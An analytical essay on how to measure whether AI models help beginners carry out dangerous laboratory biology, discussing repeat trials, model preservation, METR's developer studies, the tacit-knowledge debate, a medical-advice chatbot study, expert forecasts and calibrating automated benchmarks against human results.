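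The second comparison group might be more useful than the second AI group. Every threshold stated as a ratio depends on how often beginners succeed without AI. That rate does not depend on which models are current, but it may well depend on the recruits. Hong and colleagues report that half of Active Site's participants were in biological sciences or related fields, and only 18% came from outside science and engineering. If a second laboratory with similar recruits found a success rate without AI of 15% instead of 6.6%, neither figure would be reliable on its own.

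A repeat can confirm the original result only if the tasks, pass marks, training and recruitment stay the same. Keeping them the same is not straightforward, because Active Site changed some of its rules during the trial. On the second day, after few people had passed the warm-up, it introduced an easier standard for moving on to the next tasks. People who still hadn't met that standard by the tenth day could move on anyway. A second team would presumably apply the amended rules from the start, including the lower pass mark for virus production. If it also supplied more material than Active Site did, that task would become easier and the two success rates would no longer be comparable.

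A repeat trial needs new participants. Researchers can sometimes recruit fewer people by having each person do some tasks with a model and others without it, which cancels out differences in ability. This doesn't suit laboratory beginners, because someone who has learned to keep cells alive with a model's help still knows how to do it without the model.

### Keeping old models available

An exact repeat also needs the old models, which developers may have changed or withdrawn. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a developer updated a public model while the researcher's team was still designing its experiment. The model began refusing many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. In a three-month trial, a team could miss an update like this and end up comparing results from different versions of the model.

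Repeating a trial requires more than the model's stored weights. People use a model together with its standing instructions, safety filters and tools such as web search or a place to run code, and a change in any of these can change the result. Interviewees wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study and to label each version of the model and its settings. Developers could also give approved researchers access to stored versions in a secure environment, without releasing anything publicly. If a stored model has web search, it would find different pages from those available in the original trial, so researchers who wanted a strict repeat would have to switch search off or accept the difference.

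Retiring a model can disrupt even tests that involve no people. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) reanalyses the answers that seven models gave to 600 multiple-choice questions. Forty-five of the questions had ambiguous or duplicate answer options and needed repair after the original run. One model, made by the French company Mistral, had been retired and could not answer the repaired questions, so the reanalysis had to drop all 45 for every model. Dropping 7.5% of the questions does little harm, but a human trial cannot be repeated exactly once the model it used is unavailable.

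For a trial of dangerous capabilities, the stored version would lack the usual filters. The developer would have to protect it for years and keep it available to outsiders after it had stopped earning money. That burden is real, but small compared with the cost of a trial whose models nobody can test again.

### New models in the middle of a trial

Active Site chose to give participants in the AI group new models as they came out during the trial. The participants started with the leading models of June 2025. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 7, for the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from August 18, for the last five.

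Adding new models during the trial is realistic, because an attacker would also switch to a better model as soon as one appeared. The comparison between the groups is also still fair, since everyone in the AI group got each new model on the same day. But the result is for eight weeks' access to a changing set of models, and nobody can say how much any one of them helped. For example, a person who passed a task in July did so without GPT-5. Active Site also released its tasks at different times, so the newer models were probably available for a larger share of the work on later tasks, which may partly explain differences in uplift between tasks.

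Records of which models people used can't establish a new model's effect, because people who switched to GPT-5 on its first day were probably keener or more stuck than those who didn't. A trial could instead randomly assign some people to get the new model immediately and others to stay with the old ones. In Active Site's trial, that would have left about 38 people in each group with two and a half weeks remaining, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. A continuous trial would face this choice between usage records and random assignment with every release.

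The models should stay fixed during a trial that informs a decision about one release. Letting them change makes more sense when the trial is meant to find out what a determined amateur could have done over a summer.

### Testing a new model with the old design

Suppose Active Site repeats its trial in 2027 with the newest models and finds an uplift of 10 percentage points. The first trial found −1.4 points, so the measured uplift would have risen by 11.4 points. The first estimate is uncertain by more than 8 points in either direction. If the second is about as uncertain, the rise is uncertain by about 12 points and could be due to chance rather than better models.

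A larger rise in a repeat trial would be convincing, but better models might not be its only cause. The new participants will have used chatbots for longer and may be better at using them. In 2025, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although sharing a photograph of failed work is an obvious way to get advice on it.

Storing old model versions would let researchers separate the effect of better models from that of more skilled users. A new trial would have two AI groups, one with the 2025 models and one with the latest, and a comparison group without AI. In a hypothetical result, 7% of people succeed without AI, 13% with the old models and 22% with the new ones. All three groups come from the same pool of recruits, so the 9-point gap between the AI groups is due to the models. The first trial found no uplift from the old models, so their 6-point uplift in the new trial would be due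 to more skilled users, other changes since 2025, or chance. At Active Site's group sizes, the new trial would need about 230 people, while two separate trials of 153 people each could not separate the two effects.

### Reusing the old comparison group

A cheaper plan is to recruit only a new AI group and compare it with the 76 people who worked without AI in 2025. This would halve the number of recruits but give up random assignment.

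The 2025 success rate without AI, 6.6%, may be out of date because the internet and the people who use it have changed. Even with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked, participants can still read web pages written with AI and use what they learned from chatbots at school. Both groups in 2025 named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so better videos might also raise the success rate without AI. If that rate has risen to 12%, a trial that still uses 6.6% as its baseline will overstate how much the new model helps.

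The old figure is also imprecise. Five successes among 76 people are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. If 20% of a new AI group succeeded, the uplift could be from 1.4-fold to sevenfold, before allowing for chance variation in the new group.

Recruiting a smaller new comparison group is a better way to save money than reusing the old one. If a model raises the success rate from 6.6% to 21.6%, a trial with 102 people in the AI group and 51 in the comparison group measures the increase about as precisely as an even split of the same 153 people. The AI group needs more participants because its higher success rate is harder to measure precisely. The old comparison group can still provide a rough check on whether the baseline has moved, but with so few successes it would reveal only a large change.

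### Tasks that are already public

Another problem with repeating a trial using the same tasks is that models may have learned them in training. Hong and colleagues describe Active Site's tasks and pass marks in detail, as good scientific practice requires. A later analysis by SecureBio and RAND also prints the correct choices for one step of the DNA assembly task. Any model trained since that analysis was published in November 2026 may have been trained on them. The comparison group could also find them with a search engine, so the step might become easier for both groups.

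The remedy is to change the details but test the same skill, which is easy for a step that amounts to a puzzle. The new version might be harder or easier, though, and only testing it on people can show whether it is. The hands-on tasks are less vulnerable, because reading a pass mark doesn't help anyone reach it. The task of measuring small volumes of liquid, for example, could stay unchanged. In 2025, 78% of the comparison group passed it. If a later comparison group did much better or worse, the new recruits would probably differ from the old ones in ability.

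Researchers proposed a shared task library to Paskov and colleagues. To support repeated trials, the library would need several versions of each task, tested on people for difficulty and kept private until a team used them. A consortium of organisations could contribute the tasks. Private tasks are harder for outsiders to criticise, so the library should probably publish each version after its last use. Paskov and colleagues warn that standard tasks may lead researchers to measure what is easy to measure instead of what matters. A poor task would distort every trial that used it.

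### METR's second study of software developers

METR has already tried to repeat a trial of software developers with newer models. The first study used data from February to June 2025 and involved 16 developers, according to Fortune. Each developer listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took longer when they could use AI.

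In August 2025 METR began a second study with newer tools, in which 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first study. METR (2026) calls the data an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping.

| | Developers | Hourly pay | Effect of AI on time taken (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 16 | $150 | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) |
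| Second study, returning developers | 10 | $50 | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
| Second study, new developers | 47 | $50 | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |

A task that takes ten hours without AI would take 11.9 hours with it by the first estimate, 8.2 by the second and 9.6 by the third. That looks like rapid progress, and METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026, but many developers had become unwilling to work without it. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them unaided. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

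The missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most, so the study probably understates the benefit. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. If AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps those last two tasks out of the study, the measured saving is only 10%.

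METR had also cut the pay by two-thirds, which probably made people less willing to do tasks the slow way. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Because the models, the tools, the pay and most of the people had all changed since the first study, the difference between the two results is weak evidence about the models alone.

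### Whether beginners would refuse too

Active Site's trial shows few signs of the same trouble. Its participants couldn't hold tasks back, because everyone had the same five. Before the draw, Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment, and it then kept each person in one group for the whole trial. Excluding people at that stage couldn't make the two groups unequal, though it could make the participants less typical. The outcome was a physical sample that passed or failed, so nobody had to estimate their own working time.

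Attendance was also almost the same in both groups, and 64 people in each met the attendance standard. Any resentment beginners felt about working without AI in the summer of 2025 didn't make them leave. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol.

The students also had much less to lose than METR's developers, because they were paid to learn an unfamiliar skill from videos, while the developers had to do some of the work on their own projects more slowly, without AI. But even in 2025 the comparison group became more convinced over the weeks that AI would have helped. A student who has used a chatbot for every assignment since school may find eight weeks without one intolerable, particularly if everyone knows that the AI group is doing well.

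The resulting bias could go in either direction. Uplift looks too small if the most skilled AI users refuse to take part, because the trial loses the people a model would help most. It looks too large if members of the comparison group join and then give up, because they count as failures under Active Site's rules. A repeat should therefore report how many people refused random assignment and how many left each group.

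METR is considering fixed tasks and assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. Active Site already does both. METR may also try shorter, more intense experiments and higher pay. Higher pay would suit a laboratory trial, but a much shorter trial would not show what people can learn over two months.

Trials with experts are more likely to run into the problem METR had. A biologist who uses AI every day is much more like METR's developers than like Active Site's students. Researchers may have only a few years left to recruit a normal comparison group for such trials.

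### Why the beginners failed

Whether an old result applies to a new model depends largely on what caused it. When Active Site found no significant uplift, some people concluded that beginners lacked tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't easily supply. Others thought the models of mid-2025 had given poor advice. If the problem was tacit knowledge, a newer chatbot may not help much either, but if it was poor advice, the finding could be out of date as soon as a better model comes out.

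For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a team from SecureBio and RAND read the AI group's conversations with the models during the trial and reconstructed what each person had done. For DNA assembly, participants had to choose the right pieces from a stock of 17, and a suitable way of joining them, before doing any work by hand. This step is purely computational, so a chatbot should be especially useful for it.

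In the original coding, the puzzle was hardly an obstacle. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those counted as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) completed the task, which suggests that the other 44 failed at the hands-on work.

But the original coding counted people as correct if the right pieces were among those they had requested, and many had requested several. The laboratory notebooks showed that, in their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, so the success rate for the hands-on work could be as high as 41%.

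This is good evidence that lack of manual skill was not the only barrier. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and then done as well as those 29, about 25 would have completed the task. That would be 32% of the AI group, compared with the 18% of the comparison group who actually succeeded. Because the 41% success rate is based on only 29 people, the number completing the task could be anywhere from about 15 to 36.

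The calculation is probably too optimistic, as Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge. They point out that people who chose wrongly might have failed at the laboratory work anyway. Those who solved the puzzle may also have been more careful in general. The recoding also uses only each person's last attempt, so someone who began with the right pieces, failed in the laboratory and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having chosen wrongly, even though the original problem was manual.

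The same figures for the comparison group would also help. Its members had to solve the puzzle too, without a chatbot, and slightly more of them completed the task. The recoding therefore explains much of why people in the AI group failed, but it can't show how much of the missing uplift was due to bad advice.

### Putting old questions to new models

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly written questions much better. Without repeating the trial with 153 new participants, they conclude that a future trial could find more uplift.

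A researcher gives a newer model a question that a real beginner asked, along with the conversation up to that point, and checks whether the new advice is correct. These questions are more realistic than a simulated beginner's because real people wrote them, with missing details and misunderstandings. The researcher can put them to every new model at very little cost.

Rerunning only the questions that an old model got wrong can exaggerate a newer model's improvement. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and gets 50 wrong. If a researcher reruns only those 50, the same model will get about 25 of them right, and will appear to have corrected half its mistakes without having changed. A fair test reruns the old model alongside the new one, which is another reason to keep old versions. It also includes questions that the old model answered well, in case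 the new one has got worse at them.

A rerun is also reliable only for the next answer, because the beginner wrote each later message in response to the old model's reply. A better reply might have led to a different question, or to none. If the researcher feeds the rest of the old conversation to the new model, that model has to respond to a person who is reacting to advice it never gave.

A rerun also can't show what the person would have done at the bench. They might have ignored the right answer, as people do when a video contradicts it, or followed it and failed at the next step. They might have finished two weeks earlier and used the time to master another task. Someone who gave up in the third week might have carried on. These effects could make the real gain smaller or larger than the improvement in the answers. The calculation of 25 successes has the same weakness, since it assumes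 that correct advice would have changed only the choice of pieces.

### How long a finding lasts

Findings about what models can't do tend to go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a claim as expired if the trend across models had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. Of the 50 claims, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 still held and 3 had become stronger.

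The claims that expired were mostly about failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. In 2023, 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake, whereas recent models rarely invent any. The claims that lasted were mostly about models' preferences and judgement. Giving bad advice about which pieces of DNA to join is a failure of ability, so a finding that models do this belongs with those that expire.

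These claims, however, are about what models write, not what people achieve with them, so Queen and Zou could rerun all 50 on 20 models. The result of a human trial depends partly on people's manual skill, patience and judgement, which change much more slowly than models do. It may therefore hold for longer than a typical claim about a model, but nobody has yet repeated a large laboratory trial to test this.

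Expert judgement is a poor substitute for repeating a trial. Before Active Site's trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*). Hong and colleagues report that the group expected 12% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it, an uplift of 15 percentage points, but the trial found none. The forecasters now have one real result to work from, but to predict the next one they would have to guess how much a beginner at the bench gains from better advice, which no rerun can measure.

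A developer can still use reruns to decide when an old trial is no longer reassuring. If the AI group failed partly because of a mistake that the developer's new model no longer makes, the developer shouldn't cite that trial as evidence that the new model is safe. The developer could learn this from a rerun in days, without measuring the new model's uplift. Measuring that uplift would still take another summer and a new group of beginners.

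## Whether automated tests predict what people achieve

Developers could skip most human trials if automated scores predicted how much a model helps people. Only a few studies have measured both how well models do alone and how well people do with them. In the two largest, on biology questions and medical advice, people using the models mostly did worse than the models alone.

### Novices at a computer

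In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered the questions in six of the sets over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills attempted the other two sets. Most of them did a single task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for most questions to 13 hours for the longest task. People with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

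After adjustment for variability, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the odds were about 0.053 without AI and 0.21 with it, roughly four times as high. Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to accuracy between 2.4 and 5.3 times as high.

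The average hides large differences between tasks.

| Task set | Score without AI | Score with AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 |
| Questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 |
| One of three coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 |

The scores without AI are low partly because a person gets credit on the first two sets only by choosing every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Both groups scored zero on another of the coding tasks.

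AI gave no advantage on the long virology task, perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the most important scientific paper. They suggest that participants then mainly had to read the paper rather than search for information. If so, the models may have helped in the other tasks largely by finding things that a novice wouldn't know how to look for. The evidence is thin, since only about 15 people did this task and their instructions left out a required section.

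Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The comparison favors the novices, because they had 90 minutes per question on these sets and the experts had 15 to 30.

### Falling short of the model

Novices using AI often scored lower than the models they used. On a set of molecular biology questions, the novices scored 25.3% and the best model alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%. On the human pathogen questions, the novices did about as well as the average model.

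Participants working with models scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. This might show that people and models can achieve more together than either can alone. But a few participants had found questions from this set posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. The study also used only 18 questions from the set, with one participant for each.

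These novices had an advantage over real amateurs, because they were given a written question that they could paste into the chatbot. They still lost many of the marks that the model would have earned on its own. About 83% of participants with AI tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some of the checking probably led them to reject correct answers. Participants with AI were also overconfident, since they were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% sure.

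The models' scores when working alone would therefore have led a developer to overestimate what novices could achieve on most of these tasks, but models that did well alone did help people a great deal. The laboratory results gave much less support for using automated tests to predict what people achieve.

### Why the laboratory result was so different

Active Site ran its trial in the summer when Claude Opus 4 and o3 were leading models, and its participants used both. The choice of models therefore can't explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. The odds ratio for AI's effect was 4.16 for work at a computer, but about 1.8 for keeping cells alive in the laboratory and slightly below 1 for assembling DNA.

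Laboratory work needs manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply, but this can't fully explain the result unless the models were also less useful for planning than they were at the computer. A lack of manual skill would make the effect of AI smaller in percentage points, but it wouldn't necessarily change the ratio between the success rates with and without AI. Suppose 5% of people work out a correct plan without AI and 17% with it, and 40% of people in either group can carry out a correct plan. Then 2% succeed without AI and 6.8% with it. A trial of 153 people would probably be too small to detect that difference, but the success rate is still 3.4 times as high with AI. Active Site's 95% interval for this ratio on the core tasks ended at 2.62.

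The results across tasks also fit this explanation badly. Active Site reports that the models showed signs of helping with tasks that involve tacit knowledge. The clearest gain was in keeping cells alive, which takes a careful hand and practice at judging whether cells look healthy. There was no gain in DNA assembly, which begins with a problem that a person can solve entirely at a computer.

Wrong advice better explains the failures in DNA assembly. Rodriguez and colleagues used participants' laboratory notebooks to trace many of them to a wrong choice of pieces or method, and found frequent wrong advice in the transcripts. The models had high benchmark scores, but a model can beat most experts on a difficult test and still get half the questions wrong, as the best one did in molecular biology. If a task involves five independent decisions and the advice on each is right 80% of the time,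 all five will be right only 33% of the time.

Newer models still make mistakes of this kind when the task is large enough. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can produce a complete, workable plan for assembling DNA. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of attempts at developing a protocol. Given ten attempts at each of the 50 tasks, it solved 36 (72%). Most failures were near misses that left out a check an experienced molecular biologist would routinely make. An expert who can recognise the good plan among ten might therefore get close to 72%, while a beginner who takes the first one gets 27%. No single automated score can describe how much the model helps each of them.

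Hong and colleagues emphasise how people's questions differ from benchmark questions. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, but beginners may not know the right terms, which details matter, what to ask next or whether an answer is complete. This is plausible, but the trial provides little direct evidence for it. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to keep cells alive (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). That interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit, and heavy users might have been those having the most trouble.

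Researchers could test this explanation cheaply with the existing transcripts. An expert would rewrite the beginners' questions in technical language without adding any facts, and the same models would answer both versions. If the answers were equally good, the beginners' wording would not be the problem. A second rewrite could add the facts the beginners left out.

The comparison group's time and resources also affect uplift, and this effect can't be measured from a benchmark or a model's transcript. People without AI had 90 minutes to answer a question about an unfamiliar subject at a computer, but 156 hours, unlimited attempts and YouTube in the laboratory. By the third week, they could find for themselves much of what a chatbot could have told them on the first day. This would reduce uplift even if the model's advice were perfect. Giving everyone the right paper may have had the same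 effect in the long virology task.

Wrong advice from models and a comparison group with good resources seem to explain most of the gap between test scores and what people achieve. Badly written questions seem to make the advice worse. Better models should give less wrong advice and may cope better with badly written questions, but a patient person without a model can still learn as much from videos.

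### The dispute over tacit knowledge

If a lack of manual skill isn't what stopped most beginners, developers can't rely on it to keep amateurs from making weapons. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio make a similar argument in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026). They think people use the term "tacit knowledge" for abilities that differ greatly in difficulty. By their estimates, a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a procedure in the right order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They believe the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

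They argue that many people can learn these skills, citing the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an international biology competition each year. But most of these people had teachers. Active Site's comparison group is better evidence because its members had neither a teacher nor AI. Even so, 78% of them learned to measure small volumes of liquid accurately and 55% kept cells alive. Only 6.6% completed all three core tasks, but this also fits SecureBio's estimates, since eight weeks of half-days is a short time to learn whole procedures.

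Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, takes the opposite view in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that written instructions always leave out some of what their authors know. Her main example is the Soviet anthrax programme. A production site in Kazakhstan received detailed protocols and samples from the institute that had designed the weapon, but could not produce it until scientists from that institute came to work alongside its staff. Even then, adapting the process to the site took another three years. She adds that some knowledge exists only in teams and disappears when they break up. A chatbot's advice is also a set of written instructions, and a beginner can't tell when it is wrong. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* similarly argues that people acquire laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship.

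The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. The Soviet site was trying to make a weapon on an industrial scale, so its difficulties are little evidence of whether an amateur could make a small amount of something dangerous. But SecureBio's argument depends on there being a simple route, which nobody can demonstrate in public without helping an attacker. Ouagrham-Gormley's point about combining stages also makes it harder to extrapolate from Active Site's results, because the trial kept its tasks separate.

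Both novice studies give good support to Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that beginners can't check a model's advice. The warning may become less important if models become nearly always right, because beginners would then have less need to check them. Neither Ouagrham-Gormley nor SecureBio thinks benchmark scores are enough to settle the question. She wants policy to be based on observation of what scientists who use AI can actually do, and SecureBio helped to run one of the novice studies.

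### Medical advice from chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, is the largest study to compare automated tests directly with people's results. It tested whether chatbots could help people decide what to do about symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and gave each person one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden and severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed the right answers beforehand.

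The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. They collected 600 responses for each of the four options. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
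| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models were no better than the comparison group at choosing an action and significantly worse at naming a condition, where the comparison group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. So the models gave people no uplift on a task where their own scores were almost perfect. Unlike Active Site's trial, this one was large enough that the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

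The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that people began 16 of them with only part of the necessary information. People also left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people's final lists were hardly more accurate.

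Multiple-choice tests would not have revealed this problem. The researchers compared each model's score on 236 relevant questions from a common medical benchmark with people's results on the matching scenario, and found little correlation. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

These results apply only partly to dangerous tasks. The participants were paid £2.25 to play a role and had no pain and nothing at stake, whereas an attacker with six months to work would ask more questions. The models are also two years old, but GPT-4o and the others were already good enough to solve these cases alone, so better medical knowledge could have added very little. Any improvement would have to come mostly from models that ask for missing details and make clear which of their suggestions to believe.

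### Simulated patients and customers

The simulated patients did better than real people on both measures. They reproduced a little over half of the drop in performance between models alone and people using them for naming conditions, and none of the drop for choosing an action. Bean and colleagues also found that, across scenarios, simulated results were only weakly related to real ones for choosing an action and unrelated for naming conditions. A developer therefore can't correct the simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount.

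Simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Real people given the same scenario made different choices. This is a serious weakness in a test for misuse, where a developer may care mostly about the most capable few per cent of users.

Simulated customers in Zhou and colleagues' study came closer to matching real ones in one respect. The researchers grouped the customer service tasks by difficulty and compared the assistant's success rate with real and simulated customers in each group. When GPT-4o played the customer, the average gap was 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points between different batches of real people. GPT-4o therefore predicted the assistant's success rate almost as well as another batch of people did, even though it communicated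 very differently from them. Other simulators did worse, with gaps of up to 22 points.

The difference between the two studies may come from who does the final step. In customer service, the assistant changes the booking itself once it knows what the customer wants. In the medical trial, people had to understand the advice and choose an answer, and many failed at this. Simulated users may therefore be reasonable stand-ins for people who only give instructions to an agent, as in some cyber tasks. A beginner in a laboratory is much more like the people in the medical trial, because they have to understand the advice and act on it themselves.

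### What experts and forecasters expected

Experts could also estimate uplift without a trial, using a model's test scores and their own knowledge. Active Site's trial was a good test of this because, before anyone outside the trial knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the share of beginners who would complete all three core tasks.

| Forecasters | Median without AI | Median with AI |
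|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest to the result, and virologists were furthest from it. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and the institute found no statistically significant differences between them.

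Luck could explain the forecasters' error about people without AI. At the predicted success rate of 12%, about nine of the 76 people in the comparison group would have finished, and five did. The error about people with AI was too large for luck to explain. At the predicted rate of 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have finished, and four did. Forecasters had overestimated both how much a high-scoring model would help and how far beginners would get.

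The forecasters may have given the result too much weight. After seeing it, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and 11% in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts were between 6% and 7.5%. The trial had brought the forecasters into much closer agreement than its data justified. It was underpowered, and the 2025 rate itself could have been anywhere from about 2% to 13%. By late 2026, models had also stopped making some of the mistakes that held the beginners back.

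Their median forecast for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 people who answered again left their forecasts unchanged. This is reasonable, since the trial covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. But expert opinion about risk would be a poor trigger for safeguards, because it responds slowly even to a surprising result.

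Forecasts are still worth collecting before each trial, as Righetti recommends in his METR post. They make it harder for people to claim afterwards that they had expected the result. Comparing forecasts with results over several trials would also show whether experts were getting better at judging uplift from test scores.

### How to calibrate an automated test

To predict uplift from an automated score, researchers need to pair each model's score with the success rate of people using that model. Active Site's trial supplies only one pair because its AI group used several models together, and one pair can't show how much uplift rises with the score.

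A single trial could supply several pairs if it had one AI group per model and one comparison group shared by all of them. The models should range from weak to strong, which is another reason for developers to keep old versions. With four models and 77 people in each of the five groups, the trial would need 385 people and cost about $4.8 million at Active Site's rate per participant.

Suppose the four models scored 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on an automated test, and 7%, 12%, 17% and 22% of the people using them succeeded. A straight line through these points predicts that 26% of people would succeed with a new model that scored 95%. Because each group is small, the prediction would be uncertain by about plus or minus 10 percentage points. A trial of the new model with another 77 people would be about as precise, but it would take months. The prediction would take minutes, and the researchers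 could repeat it for every new model.

The 10-point margin depends on the line staying straight beyond the strongest model in the trial, where developers most need the prediction. Uplift could level off there because manual skill limits everyone, or rise steeply once a model is reliable enough for beginners to follow without checking. Researchers should therefore predict each new model's result before testing the model with people, and recalibrate if the prediction is wrong.

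The medical trial also suggests that automated tests could rank models in the wrong order. Llama 3 named the most relevant conditions when it worked alone, Command R+ mentioned them most often in conversations, and people who used GPT-4o listed the most correct ones. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. But if one model is better at asking questions and another has more medical knowledge, a knowledge score will not rank them by how well people do with them.

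Adding more benchmarks may not improve predictions much. Righetti notes that many benchmark scores are highly correlated across subjects, so five tests of knowledge may provide little more information than one. A better second test would measure something different, such as whether a model detects missing information, can handle a badly written question or corrects a beginner's mistake. Transcripts of past trials are a good source of such tests.

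The same pairs could calibrate simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) judges simulators by training assistants on conversations with each one and testing which assistants real people prefer. Simulated beginners should similarly be judged by whether their success rates with several models match those of real beginners, and much less by whether they sound like beginners.

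A calibration of automated tests against a human trial applies only to people and tasks similar to those in the trial. One based on beginners in a laboratory could not be used to estimate how much a model helps a team of specialists, and it would become outdated as people get better at using AI. A developer would need to run a new trial occasionally to check the calibration, but not for every model.

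### Decisions that automated tests can support

Automated tests are already good enough for decisions where a false alarm has minor consequences. A developer can use a high score to decide to start building filters, keep existing ones in place or choose a model for the next human trial. For these decisions, it needs to know only that the model is better than earlier ones at something an attacker would find useful, not the exact uplift. Automated tests can also replace a human trial when the model does the whole task, as in some cyberattacks.

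Using a low score to clear a model now takes more care. GPT-6 Astra succeeds in only 27% of single attempts in *BenchBench-Cloning*, but it solves most of the tasks within ten attempts, so the low score doesn't prove that the model would be useless to someone who can judge its plans. A developer that wants to rule out a danger should report the model's score when an expert picks the best of many attempts. If the model still fails almost every task, a trial with beginners would probably add little.

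No current automated test can measure the size of the uplift. In the medical trial, people got no uplift despite a model score near 95%. Yet models that answered only about half the questions correctly on several biology sets more than tripled novices' overall accuracy. A developer still needs evidence from human trials to justify removing safeguards on the grounds that a model gives people little help, and a regulator needs it to justify holding back a release for months on the grounds that the model helps them a lot.
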